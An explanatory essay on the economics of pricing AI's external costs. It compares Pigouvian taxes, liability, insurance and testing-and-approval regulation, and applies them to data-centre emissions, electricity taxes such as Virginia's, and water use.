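# Which harms from AI can be priced through liability, levies or insurance, and which cannot

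## External costs and three ways of charging for them

An external cost, or negative externality, is a cost that an activity imposes on other people and that whoever chooses the activity does not pay. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) list several possible external costs of artificial intelligence (AI): higher electricity and water prices near data centres, lost jobs, misinformation, discrimination, loss of privacy, weaker computer security and catastrophic risk. They note that the people harmed are usually not the people who profit. Some of these costs come from developers, the companies that train AI models, and others from deployers, the companies that use a model in a product or at work.

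Economists have three main ways of charging people for the external costs they cause. The state can tax the activity at a set amount per unit of harm. The law can make whoever caused an injury pay the victim afterwards, which is liability. An insurer can take over that possible future payment in return for a premium now. The theory behind all three developed around factory smoke, straying cattle and car accidents, which are still the easiest examples to follow.

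### A tax on smoke

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the English economist Arthur Pigou considered services that one person sells to another and that incidentally harm other people, who have no practical way to make the seller pay. One of his examples was factory smoke, which dirtied clothes and rooms, damaged buildings and vegetables, and forced people to light their lamps earlier. He called this a "heavy uncharged loss". In a note, he reported that the Manchester Air Pollution Advisory Board had compared what working-class households spent on the weekly wash in smoky Manchester and clean Harrogate in 1918. The Manchester households spent 7½ old pence a week more on fuel and washing materials, which came to over £290,000 a year for the whole city, not counting the labour of the extra scrubbing.

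To see how a tax deals with this, suppose a mill sells cloth at 20 a bale. Each bale costs the owner a little more to make than the one before, and making it causes 5 of smoke damage in the neighbourhood.

| Bale | Owner's cost | Smoke damage | Full cost | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 5 | 13 | 20 |
| Second | 11 | 5 | 16 | 20 |
| Third | 14 | 5 | 19 | 20 |
| Fourth | 17 | 5 | 22 | 20 |
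| Fifth | 21 | 5 | 26 | 20 |

Without a tax, the owner makes four bales, because the fourth brings in 3 more than it costs the mill. But it also costs the neighbours 5, so everyone taken together is 2 worse off. If the state charges 5 a bale, the fourth bale costs the owner 22 and brings in only 20, so the owner stops at three. This charge is a Pigouvian tax, which is a tax per unit of an activity, equal to the external cost of one more unit.

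A tax that is too low may not reduce the smoke. A tax of 2 a bale would raise the owner's cost for the fourth bale to 19, still under the price, so the mill would still make four bales and the treasury would collect 8. Even at the right rate, the mill makes three bales, which do 15 of damage. That damage is worth accepting because buyers value the cloth above its full cost, but the 15 in tax goes to the state, not to the people doing the extra washing.

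An official could instead order the mill to fit a device that removes the smoke, but the order may be wasteful if the official doesn't know what the device costs, as the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell explains in *Economic Analysis of Property Law* (2003). Suppose the smoke does 100 of harm and the device costs either 75 or 150. Ordering the mill to fit it is right at 75 but wasteful at 150. A tax of 100 on the smoke gives the right result in both cases, because the owner knows what the device costs and will fit it at 75 or pay the tax at 150. The state still has to know the size of the harm, but not the cost of avoiding it.

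That advantage depends on the tax base, the quantity the state measures to set the charge. In the cloth example, the base was the number of bales. An owner who stopped the smoke from the chimney would still have paid 5 a bale, so the levy gave the owner no reason to stop it.

### Coase and the bargain

Ronald Coase, in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), rejected the starting point of this approach. Stopping the smoke also harms the mill owner and the people who want cloth, so the choice is which harm to allow. If the two sides can bargain freely, they will settle on the less serious harm whatever the law is.

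His example was a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's land and destroy crops. Adding a third steer to a herd of two destroys another $3 of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage, the third steer costs him an extra $3. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep only two, and he gives up that money if he keeps the third. Either way, he keeps the third steer only if it is worth more to him than his other costs plus $3, so the law affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

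Coase called the assumption that bargaining is free "very unrealistic". The parties have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. His example of a case where this costs too much was smoke, which may affect "a vast number of people". Shavell adds that people in a large group tend to leave the bargaining to one another, and that some never learn what is harming them. The Manchester figures work out at about £1.60 a year for each of roughly 180,000 households, too little for any of them to open negotiations over a great many chimneys. Several of the AI harms on Faivre and Cen's list, misinformation above all, look more like the Manchester laundry case than the case of the farmer's field.

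Even two neighbours can fail to agree on a deal that would benefit both. Suppose a device that removes smoke would cost the polluter 30 and save the neighbour 50. Any payment between 30 and 50 would leave both better off. But if the neighbour thinks the device probably costs only 20, the sensible opening offer is a little over 20, and the polluter refuses it.

Coase argued that the state should not necessarily step in when bargaining breaks down, because regulation has its own costs, officials make mistakes, and doing nothing is sometimes the cheapest option. The part of his argument that still holds is the need to compare the actual costs of each arrangement for each harm.

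### Liability as a price paid afterwards

A Pigouvian tax is charged ex ante, before anyone knows whether harm will follow, and is based on the expected harm. Liability is charged ex post, for harm that has happened, and the money goes to the victim. According to *The Corrective Tax versus Liability*, legislatures have used corrective taxes mainly against pollution, while much of the control of other harms comes through liability.

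Liability has two basic rules. Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took too little care. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, compares the rules using an accident that would cost the victim 100 and that the injurer can make less likely by spending money on precautions.

| Care taken | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Injurer's expected cost, strict liability | Injurer's expected cost, negligence |
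|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 6 |

Moderate care is best for society because it costs 3 and prevents 5 of expected loss, while high care costs another 3 and prevents only 2 more. Strict liability and negligence both lead the injurer to choose moderate care. Under strict liability, the injurer bears the cost of both the care and the losses, and so chooses the level of care with the lowest total. Under negligence, the court sets moderate care as the standard, and an injurer who meets it pays no damages. The American judge Learned Hand expressed that standard as a formula in a 1947 opinion, under which a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose burden was less than the probability of the loss multiplied by the size of the loss.

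Strict liability and negligence lead to different amounts of the activity. Under negligence, a careful injurer pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so victims bear the remaining expected loss of 10 each time. In Shavell's example, doing the activity once is worth 40 to the injurer, a second time adds 20, a third adds 9 and a fourth adds 2. The full cost each time, care plus expected accidents, is 13, so the best number of times is two. A strictly liable injurer bears that full cost and stops at two. Under negligence, the injurer bears only the 3 for care and does it a third time. With no liability, the injurer takes no care and does it four times.

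The difference between negligence and strict liability hardly matters for mowing lawns, but it matters a good deal for activities that stay dangerous even when people do them properly, such as blasting. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, extends the point to any conduct that courts find hard to include in a standard of care, such as research and development. He also notes that negligence is the usual rule and that the law reserves strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities. Under negligence, a developer who takes the care a court would require therefore pays nothing for the remaining harm, so liability gives it no reason to train fewer models or release them less widely.

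### Insurance

In Shavell's example, a company that takes moderate care has a one in ten chance of a bill for 100. Most companies would rather pay a known sum, and an insurer with many such customers can take on the risk for a premium of 10, plus something for its own costs and profit. If the insurer can see how careful each customer is, companies still have an incentive to take care. A careless company would pay a premium of 15, while a moderately careful one would pay 10 for the premium and 3 for the care, and so save 2. The premium then works much like a Pigouvian tax set by the insurer.

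Insurers often cannot see how much care a company takes, so they charge every customer the same premium, and a fully covered company gains nothing by spending 3 on care. This weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss is called moral hazard. Insurers usually respond by covering only part of the loss, but the company's share has to be large enough to make care worthwhile. On the figures above, care reduces the expected loss by 5, so a company gains from spending 3 on it only if it bears more than 60 of each loss of 100.

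Adverse selection is a separate problem that begins before anyone signs a policy. Suppose half the companies in an industry have expected losses of 5 and half have expected losses of 15, and each company knows its own risk but the insurer does not. A premium of 10 would cover the average loss. The safer companies may find that poor value and leave, and the insurer then has to charge the remaining companies 15.

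Many countries delayed allowing liability insurance for decades because of worries about moral hazard, and the Soviet Union never allowed it. Shavell thinks the worry is misplaced in the basic case. Victims still get full payment, and injurers buy insurance because it leaves them better off. His argument needs changing where an injurer could not have paid the full damages without insurance.

Liability insurance puts a price on a harm only if the law makes someone liable for it. The premium depends on the damages a court might award, which may be far less than the harm. Weil (2024) would put liability at the centre of AI governance, but concedes in *The limits of liability* that AI-generated misinformation or election interference is unlikely to give rise to a claim. Where no claim is possible, the expected damages are zero, so a law requiring every developer to carry liability insurance would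 add nothing to the cost of spreading falsehoods.

People can insure themselves against being harmed. Such a policy may pay the victim promptly, but the victim has paid the premium, and the company that caused the harm pays nothing. Insurance is still a much cheaper way than liability to get money to victims. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives, and concludes that the system must be justified largely by the care it induces.

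### The smoke and the cheaper shop

Some losses that one business inflicts on another are not external costs of the kind that calls for a tax. Suppose a new shop sells a loaf for 8 that an older shop sold for 10, and the older shop has to match the price. The older shop's owner earns 2 less on each loaf and, like the Manchester households affected by smoke, did not agree to the loss. But each customer gains the same 2, whereas the households' extra soap and coal are used up and nobody gains them. Economists call the shopkeeper's loss a pecuniary externality, meaning an effect on others that works only through market prices or wages.

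Pigou thought it a "somewhat specious fallacy" to count such losses as a social cost. If they counted, railways should have compensated the canals, and towns should have protected their trams by refusing to license motor buses. In a note he added, as a further reason to reject the argument, that it would let the state forbid machines that replace skilled mechanics until the last of those mechanics had died. His calculation, however, treats a pound lost by one person as equal to a pound gained by another, which is harder to accept when the lost pound was someone's wages.

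Writers on AI do not always distinguish losses that come through prices from other external costs. Faivre and Cen discuss both displaced workers and higher electricity prices as externalities. If a data centre bids up the price of power, part of what households lose goes to the owners of power stations, and a Pigouvian tax should exclude that part. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator is in the same position as the canal owner, to the extent that the loss comes through the price of illustrations. Whether the generator's developer was entitled to copy the illustrator's pictures is a separate question.

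### What a levy is for

A levy is any compulsory charge on an activity, and governments impose some levies for reasons unrelated to external costs. Faivre and Cen give three reasons for taxing AI: to correct harmful behaviour, to redistribute AI's costs and gains (which includes compensating the people it hurts), and to pay for oversight. One levy can serve more than one of these purposes, but only the first puts a price on a harm. A levy does this if a company that did less harm would owe less.

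A tax on profits does not fall when a company causes less harm. Two developers with equal profits pay equal tax, even if one has taken great care over safety and the other none. The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, would take a one-time tax in stock from large AI companies to start a public fund. That may be a good way to share the gains, but a company could not reduce what it owed by causing fewer injuries. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use, which is closer to a charge for harm because a centre that uses less power pays less.

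A charge can also discourage harm without compensating those who suffer it. Britain's petrol duty, one of Pigou's own examples, rose with the amount people drove and so discouraged some of the driving that wore out the roads. But the Road Board had to spend the proceeds on new improvements rather than ordinary maintenance, so the local authorities whose roads motorists damaged still had to pay for repairs. Faivre and Cen make the general point that revenue reaches the people harmed only if a statute directs it to them.

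A levy that pays for oversight is set to cover the regulator's budget. If inspectors cost ten million pounds, the levy raises ten million pounds whether the companies they inspect do a million pounds of damage or a billion. It may therefore be many times too small or too large to serve as a price for the damage.

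## What has to be true before a charge can work

Whether a charge can put a working price on a harm depends on five conditions:

1. A measurable quantity rises and falls with the harm.
2. The law can identify the payer and reach them.
3. The payer has enough money.
4. Someone can estimate the expected loss.
5. Money can make good what the victim lost.

Taxes, liability and insurance depend on these conditions in different ways, so one may still be usable for a harm that rules out another.

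| Condition | Tax | Liability | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable quantity | Needed before any harm happens | Only the harm itself, afterwards | Needed if the premium is to reward care |
| Payer within reach | Anyone who carries on the activity | Whoever caused this victim's loss | For liability cover, the same as for liability |
| Ability to pay | Enough for the expected harm | Enough for the whole harm | Enough for the premium, and an insurer able to pay the loss |
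| Estimate of expected loss | By the state | By the company, but not by a court applying strict liability | By the insurer |
| Harm that money can make good | Needed only if the revenue is to compensate victims | Needed to compensate victims, but not to deter | Needed, because money is all a policy pays |

A data centre's electricity is easy to measure because the utility already meters it. Faivre and Cen point out that separating the part that serves AI is much harder, because a service such as a search engine generates data that developers later use to train models. Metering electricity would not help with misinformation, since a chatbot can use as much power to write a recipe as to write a hoax.

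It is easier to identify who should pay a tax than who should pay damages. A tax authority can charge every company engaged in an activity, but victims who sue have to show that a particular company caused their loss. Shavell explains that if people living near a polluting factory develop cancer, the factory owes damages only for the cancers it caused, not for those caused by other carcinogens. Victims also have little reason to sue when their loss is smaller than the cost of suing. A company that knows this may skip a precaution even if it would cost only a hundredth of the harm it would prevent.

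Courts can partly make up for harms that never lead to a lawsuit by raising damages in the cases that do. If injurers pay only one time in four, setting damages at four times the harm makes the expected payment equal the harm. But the company then needs four times as much money to pay them. A tax on the risk requires a much smaller payment at once. In an example of Shavell's, a firm with $100,000 could pay a $10,000 tax on a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm, but could pay only a tenth of the damages if the harm occurred.

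A court applying strict liability needs to know only the cost of an injury, not how likely it was. If someone slips on an icy pavement and breaks a hip, the court can use the hospital bill, even though the chance of a fall is hard to estimate. But whoever looks after the pavement still needs some idea of the risk, because liability won't lead them to clear the ice unless they expect to be charged. An insurer has to estimate the risk before it can quote a premium, and it has other criteria too.

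Money cannot replace some losses, such as a family photograph album or the life of a child. Shavell argues that people would not sensibly insure against grief, because it does not usually increase their need for money. Courts tend to base damages for a death on lost earnings, and a child's earnings are many years away, so the damages are low and give injurers too little reason to take care. He proposes compensating victims for their financial loss and fining the injurer for the rest. A charge can therefore discourage a harm that money cannot repair, as long as someone can assign the harm a monetary value.

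### Estimating beforehand or proving afterwards

A tax requires the state to estimate the harm before it happens, while liability instead requires proof of who hurt whom. Shavell's *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2010) compares the two mathematically, with oil tankers as one example.

Suppose a tanker with a strong hull causes expected harm of 5 on each voyage and one with a weak hull causes 15. If the two kinds are equally common and the tax office can count voyages but not inspect hulls, the best it can do is charge every tanker the average, 10. Strong tankers then sail too seldom and weak ones too often, and no owner saves any tax by training the crew or hiring a pilot boat. Under strict liability, the owners expect to pay 5 and 15, and no official has to assess a hull because the court only has to measure the damage from a spill that has happened.

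That advantage shrinks if some owners escape being sued. If lawsuits follow only 60% of spills, the owners expect to pay 3 and 9, so both sail too often and take too little care. Shavell shows that liability is better than the tax once the probability of a lawsuit passes some threshold, and that the tax is better if all injurers are about equally dangerous. He suggests that taxes may therefore suit air pollution, where a tonne of a pollutant does much the same harm whoever emits it and victims can rarely prove the source. Liability may suit oil spills and crane accidents, where the danger varies widely and precautions matter.

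The state can also combine liability with a tax. In Shavell's model, the best combination makes everyone who loses a lawsuit pay for the whole harm and adds a tax for the harm that doesn't lead to a lawsuit. If every tanker caused expected harm of 10 per voyage and 60% of spills led to lawsuits, the tax would be 4 per voyage.

A tax on tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, would have the same weakness as a tax on profits, because careless developers would pay the same rate as careful ones. Liability would cost careless developers more, but only for harms that victims could trace to a particular model.

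### Liability or regulation

The state can order companies to take particular precautions instead of charging them for harm. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four things that determine whether liability or regulation is better: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

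Companies often know more than officials about the risks they create, and like the tax on smoke, liability lets them use that knowledge. Victims may also know more than the state about who hurt them. But people who breathe in an invisible, odourless carcinogen may not realise they are being harmed, and in that case a state inspector is more useful than a right to sue.

Liability gives injurers too little reason to take care if they lack the money to pay or expect to escape a lawsuit. Regulation avoids both problems because it applies before anyone is hurt. Liability tends to cost less to run, because lawsuits, though expensive, arise only after harm, while inspectors have to visit safe factories as well as dangerous ones.

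Shavell concluded that the law is broadly sensible in leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly regulating many serious hazards to health and the environment. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he found that using both is generally best, because regulators know too little about risk, and liability is weakened when those who cause harm escape suit or cannot pay.

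In these terms, a delivery robot that breaks someone's leg looks like an ordinary accident, unlike a false story from an unknown user of an unknown model or an attack that costs more than the developer is worth. With AI, it is also harder to tell whether developers or officials know more about the risks, because both may be unsure how much harm a new system will do and may disagree about the odds.

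### A model of an AI developer

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023; revised September 2024) models that situation mathematically. One developer sells licences for an algorithm to N identical households over two periods, representing the short run and the long run. The developer first chooses the algorithm's innovation level, ℓ, which is how far it goes beyond existing technology. A higher ℓ costs more to develop and makes the algorithm more useful, but each further increase adds less usefulness.

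It also makes the external harm more uncertain. Each licence in use does harm of φ² to every household, where φ is a random number that averages zero. Positive and negative values of φ both cause harm because φ is squared. The expected harm per person, σ²(ℓ), is zero for existing technology and rises faster and faster as ℓ increases.

The developer charges each user everything the licence is worth to them, u, after allowing for any expected harm to the user. The developer also lives in the society the algorithm affects, so it suffers the same harm as one household. It therefore gains from immediate release whenever u is greater than σ², but society gains only if u is greater than (N + 1)σ².

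Suppose there are 99 households, a licence is worth 100 to its user, and each licence has a one in twenty chance of doing 100 of harm to every person. The expected harm is 5 per person, or 500 in all, of which the developer bears only 5. So the developer releases the algorithm at once, although society expects to lose 400 on every licence. Society would do better to test it first on a very small group, which reduces the uncertainty without removing it, and then decide whether to release it in the second period.

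Under an ex-post tax on the harm to households, the developer expects to pay 495 in tax and suffer 5 itself. It therefore faces the full 500, and its calculation is the same as society's. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that the developer will then make the socially best decisions about testing, release and the level of innovation, assuming it can pay in full and agrees with the regulator about the odds.

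| Charge | Tax the developer expects to pay per licence | Harm it expects to suffer itself | Total cost, against revenue of 100 | Releases at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Ex-post tax, paid in full | 495 | 5 | 500 | No |
| Ex-post tax, capped at revenue | 5 | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| Ex-post tax, paid in full by an optimist | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 | Yes |
| Ex-ante tax, capped at revenue | 100 | 5 | 105 | No |

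The ex-post tax fails when limited liability caps what the developer can lose. In the model, the cap is the developer's revenue, which is 100 per licence. If the harm occurs, which happens one time in twenty, households lose 9,900 per licence but the developer pays only 100. The developer therefore expects to pay 5 per licence and releases the algorithm.

With an ex-ante tax under the same ceiling, the regulator can collect only 100 of the expected 495 per licence, but that takes all the revenue. The developer would still suffer some of the harm itself, so it does not release the algorithm. In the 2024 version of the model, the ex-ante tax therefore gives the right result even with limited liability, as long as everyone agrees about the odds.

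Both taxes work less well when the developer and the regulator disagree about the chance of harm. Suppose the developer thinks it is one in a thousand, while the regulator still thinks it is one in twenty. Under an ex-post tax, even one with no ceiling, the developer releases the algorithm because it thinks it is so unlikely to owe the tax that it expects a total cost of only 10.

The regulator could base an ex-ante tax on its own estimate, and in this example that would be enough to stop the release. But the developer still underestimates its own share of the harm, at 0.1 instead of 5, so an exact correction needs a further 4.9 per licence. In a large population, the developer's share is a tiny part of the total and would change the release decision only in close cases. The developer makes a more serious error earlier, when it chooses ℓ based on its own forecast of what the tests will show.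 Correcting the tax on release leaves that forecast unchanged.

To make even the smaller correction, the regulator has to know how much harm the developer expects, and the developer has a reason to lie, because the more harm it claims to expect, the less tax it owes. If it said it expected 20 of harm per person, the extra tax of 4.9 would become a discount of 15.

The argument depends on using the regulator's estimate to measure society's interests. If the developer was right about the one in a thousand chance, a licence worth 100 would cause only 10 in expected harm, and the ex-ante tax would have blocked a useful product that the ex-post tax would have allowed. Disagreement is therefore a reason to prefer the ex-ante tax only if the regulator's estimate is better than the developer's.

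### Testing and approval

Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that the regulator instead control testing and release directly, much as drug regulators do. After the developer has built the algorithm, the regulator either permits immediate release or requires a test and uses the results to approve or forbid the algorithm. This leads to the socially best testing and release decisions for any given level of innovation, and the regulator does not need to know what the developer believes.

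But the developer may choose too high an innovation level, ℓ, even when both sides agree about the odds, because an approved algorithm can still do some harm and the developer bears only a small share of it. The regulator cannot credibly threaten to reject every algorithm except one with the ideal ℓ. Once the developer has spent the money, society is better off approving any algorithm that seems likely to do more good than harm.

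The ideal innovation level, ℓ, can be higher than the one an unregulated developer would choose. In one numerical example, the developer chooses a level of 0.6 and releases the algorithm at once. A planner would choose 0.16 if it had to release without testing, but 10.7 if it could test first. The algorithm has a one in ten chance of doing no external harm, and the test reveals whether it does any. The planner therefore does better by building something ambitious, even though it will withdraw the algorithm nine times out of ten.

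*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) reaches a stronger conclusion with a new version of the model, finding that testing and approval produce the socially best outcome even when the regulator cannot observe the developer's beliefs. In this version, the size of a test matters because a larger test is more likely to produce information. Every developer is at least as optimistic as society and wants to test on at least as many people as the regulator would. A limit on the number of test licences therefore works for all developers, but a tax at one rate per licence does not, because more optimistic developers respond to it with larger tests than less optimistic ones do.

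The stronger conclusion depends on a change in the model. The 2026 version starts with an algorithm that already exists, so it leaves out the choice of innovation level, which approval had failed to control. That problem remains for a company deciding how powerful a system to build next.

The new version also weakens the case for the ex-ante tax. With limited liability, the developer tests on too many people in the first period, although the tax still leads to the right release decision in the second. In the example above, each test licence causes society a net loss of 400 after counting its value to the user. The tax takes only the developer's 100 of revenue, so the developer loses only the 5 of harm that it suffers itself.

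Guerreiro and colleagues accept that an ex-post charge works well if developers know much more than regulators, the two mostly agree, and courts can enforce payment. They see American reliance on liability as consistent with that view, and the European Union's bans and supervised testing as closer to their own policy. They also note that developers sometimes restrict a release voluntarily, as the AI company Anthropic did with its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

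Testing and approval require a regulator with the computers and expertise to judge the results. In a 2024 count that Guerreiro and colleagues cite, industry alone had built 71 large AI models and governments had built two. The developer must also be able to withdraw the algorithm if the results are bad, but it cannot take back copies of an AI model that people have already downloaded. In the 2026 model, if release is irreversible, the regulator can only permit or forbid it at the start, using whatever estimate of the harm it has.

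## Emissions, electricity and water

Carbon dioxide emissions are the AI harm most like the factory smoke in Pigou's example, and they fit Shavell's case for taxing air pollution instead of leaving it to lawsuits. Power companies can also calculate their emissions. Jiang (2026), in *Revisiting the Missed Pigouvian Opportunity of the First Industrial Revolution*, calls them one of AI's most readily measurable external costs and proposes a uniform carbon-based tax on AI. A tax on AI in particular is harder to justify than a tax on emissions.

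### How much electricity and carbon

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand, and that their emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035. Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) reports that the agency's November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* projects slightly higher electricity use, about 1,000 TWh in 2030, and a 70% rise in emissions by then. American data centres may get 60% of their power from gas, while China is turning to coal, according to Common Dreams' *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers* (2026).

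Data centres' electricity still accounts for a small share of total emissions. In April 2025 the IEA put these emissions at 180 million tonnes, compared with 41.6 billion tonnes from all sources in 2024, as The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported. That is less than half of one per cent, and it includes data centres that are not used for AI.

Figures for a single query go out of date quickly. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours and caused 0.03 grams of emissions. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. It also finds that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI query would take less than 4 TWh a year. But making videos, reasoning at length and working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands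 of times more energy than a simple text query.

### The bill for one data centre

Dividing half of the IEA's 350 million tonnes by 485 TWh gives about 0.36 tonnes per megawatt-hour (MWh). The US Environmental Protection Agency's central estimate in 2023 was that a tonne of carbon dioxide causes $190 of damage. The table applies both figures to a site that draws 100 megawatts all year.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
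|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 100 MW × 8,760 hours | 876,000 MWh |
| Emissions | 876,000 MWh × 0.36 tonnes | About 315,000 tonnes |
| Charge for the year | 315,000 tonnes × $190 | About $60 million |
| Charge per kilowatt-hour | $60 million ÷ 876 million kWh | 6.8 cents |
| Charge per text prompt | 0.24 watt-hours at that rate | 0.0016 cents |
| Charge for a task using 1,000 times as much | 240 watt-hours at that rate | 1.6 cents |

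The charge depends heavily on the price per tonne. The same agency also gave a price of $120 if future damage is discounted more heavily, and $340 if it is discounted less. Those prices would make the charge 4.3 or 12.2 cents per kilowatt-hour.

A charge of 0.0016 cents per prompt would not lead anyone to ask a chatbot fewer questions. It would cost the developer $16 per million prompts, and the charge on the 4 TWh needed to replace all internet searches would be less than $275 million a year. By comparison, the largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital investments in 2025.

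However, the $60 million charge would nearly double the site operator's electricity bill if the operator paid 7 cents per kilowatt-hour for power. The operator would be willing to pay up to 6.8 cents more per kilowatt-hour for power that caused no emissions, and would have a stronger reason to buy efficient chips. The charge would therefore affect how companies power and equip data centres much more than how often people use AI.

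### Carbon, electricity, computing or tokens

Governments could charge for something other than carbon, such as the electricity a data centre uses, the calculations its chips perform, or the tokens its models process. The less closely that measure tracks emissions, the fewer ways a company has to lower its bill by reducing the harm.

| What the company does | Carbon price | Electricity tax | Computing tax | Token tax |
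|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers fewer queries | Bill falls | Bill falls | Bill falls | Bill falls |
| Uses a smaller model to write the same text | Bill falls | Bill falls | Bill falls | No change |
| Installs chips that need less power | Bill falls | Bill falls | No change | No change |
| Switches from gas to solar power | Bill falls | No change | No change | No change |

A token tax rewards only the first of these, the one that burdens users most. It would also need constant revision. If the state set the rate to match the emissions from an average token and the energy per token then fell tenfold in a year, the tax would be ten times too high. Some people propose token taxes as a response to automation, a purpose unrelated to carbon.

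A carbon price on all power is also easier to administer. Power stations pay for what they burn and pass the cost on, so officials don't have to separate AI from other computing. An AI-only carbon tax would need a rule for deciding which electricity a data centre had used. Google's emissions figure of 0.03 grams per prompt includes credit for clean power the company has contracted to buy. At the world average of 0.36 tonnes per MWh, the same prompt would cause almost 0.09 grams. The tax authority would have to choose between counting contracted power and using a grid average when, for example, a company buys a solar farm's output at noon but runs its servers all night.

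### Virginia's electricity tax

Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, chose to tax the electricity they use. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 through June 2028, whether they buy the power or generate it themselves. A site drawing 100 megawatts all year would owe $9.6 million.

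That is about a sixth of the $60 million in the worked example, and it rises with consumption but not with pollution. In the opinion piece *Data Centers Will Pay Same Tax on Solar Power as on Coal*, Haner objects that a site supplying its own power pays as much as one that strains the public grid. An operator that replaced gas turbines with solar panels would eliminate nearly all the emissions from its electricity but save nothing in tax.

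The law also limits what the state can keep to $600 million a year and refunds the rest to operators in proportion to the tax they paid. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax reaches that limit when data centres use about 55 TWh a year. If they used 80 TWh, they would pay $880 million and get back $280 million, leaving an average rate of 0.75 cents. Above the limit, the average charge per kilowatt-hour would therefore fall as the industry grew, even if each kilowatt-hour did as much harm as before.

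*New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly* (Scott, 2026) reports that the state's utility regulator expected about $100 million from the tax for July and August but collected about $26 million. *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million* (Kutner, 2026) reports that officials were still "optimistic" about raising $600 million a year. The shortfall is poor evidence that the tax reduced consumption, since data centres are unlikely to have cut their use by three-quarters in two months because of a charge of 1.1 cents.

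The first $600 million goes to the state's general fund, and lawmakers have used the revenue for healthcare. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, points out that this could give Virginia a stake in having more data centres. The state also encourages them by exempting their equipment from sales tax. Legislative audit staff found that the exemption returned 22 cents in state revenue for every dollar it cost, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026).

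### Where a carbon price already exists

Virginia's data centres will also pay for carbon through the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a group of eastern states that limits emissions from power stations and sells permits for them. *Assembly To Data Centers*, a post on the opinion blog Bacon's Rebellion, puts the cost at 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour from early 2027, on top of the 1.1-cent tax. Households and the smallest businesses will get their share back, but large users will pay in full.

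If a carbon price already covers the whole harm, an AI-only carbon charge makes data centres pay for the same tonne twice. A data centre would then turn away work worth more than its full cost, while an aluminium smelter using the same power would pay only once. In the worked example, however, permits cover only 1.3 cents of the 6.8 cents of harm, so data centres would still pay too little after both charges. Raising the carbon price for everyone would correct the underpayment by both data centres and the smelter.

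The number of permits also limits total emissions. Suppose the limit is 100 million tonnes and generating power for a new data centre emits 315,000 tonnes. The data centre's supplier has to buy permits that other power stations would have used, which raises the permit price until those stations or their customers cut emissions by 315,000 tonnes. Total emissions stay at 100 million tonnes. They would also stay at that level if a special tax then drove the data centre away, because the permits would become available to everyone else.

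Under a fixed cap, a new data centre makes electricity more expensive for other people but does not add to climate change. Real caps are looser, so extra demand can cause extra emissions. A utility may import power from a state that has no cap, and the eastern states sell extra permits when the price passes a set level. Small generators on a data centre's own site may fall outside the scheme, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation to be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. A government may also issue more permits if voters object to the price.

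### Moving the computing elsewhere

A company can avoid a local tax by building somewhere else. Faivre and Cen warn that taxing electricity or water may lead AI companies to "shop" for the lowest rate, including abroad. If a site moved from a grid that emitted 0.3 tonnes per MWh to one that emitted 0.6, emissions would fall in the state it left, but global emissions would rise.

According to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, the industry successfully defended its tax incentives in Virginia for years by threatening to move, until other states began considering restrictions and Senate Democrats decided that they had the stronger position. Inside Climate News' *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January* reported that the industry also warned that ending the sales-tax exemption could halt investment. Shortages of grid connections probably help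 the state, because a company that already has a connection may not give it up over a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. However, the tax has been in force for only five months, and data centres take much longer than that to plan and build.

Companies can move the training of a model abroad more easily than the work of answering users, because users notice delays. A government could try to charge for computing done abroad, as the European Union does for the carbon emitted in making imported steel and cement, but it would have to know which data centre did the work and how that site got its power.

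### Water

The harm from a data centre's water use depends much more on location than the harm from its carbon emissions does. Suppose a 100-megawatt site evaporates a litre of water for every kilowatt-hour, or 876,000 cubic metres a year. If each cubic metre costs other users 10 cents beside a full river and $5 above a shrinking aquifer, the right annual charge is about $88,000 at the river and $4.4 million at the aquifer. A single national rate would be too high beside the river, too low above the aquifer, or both.

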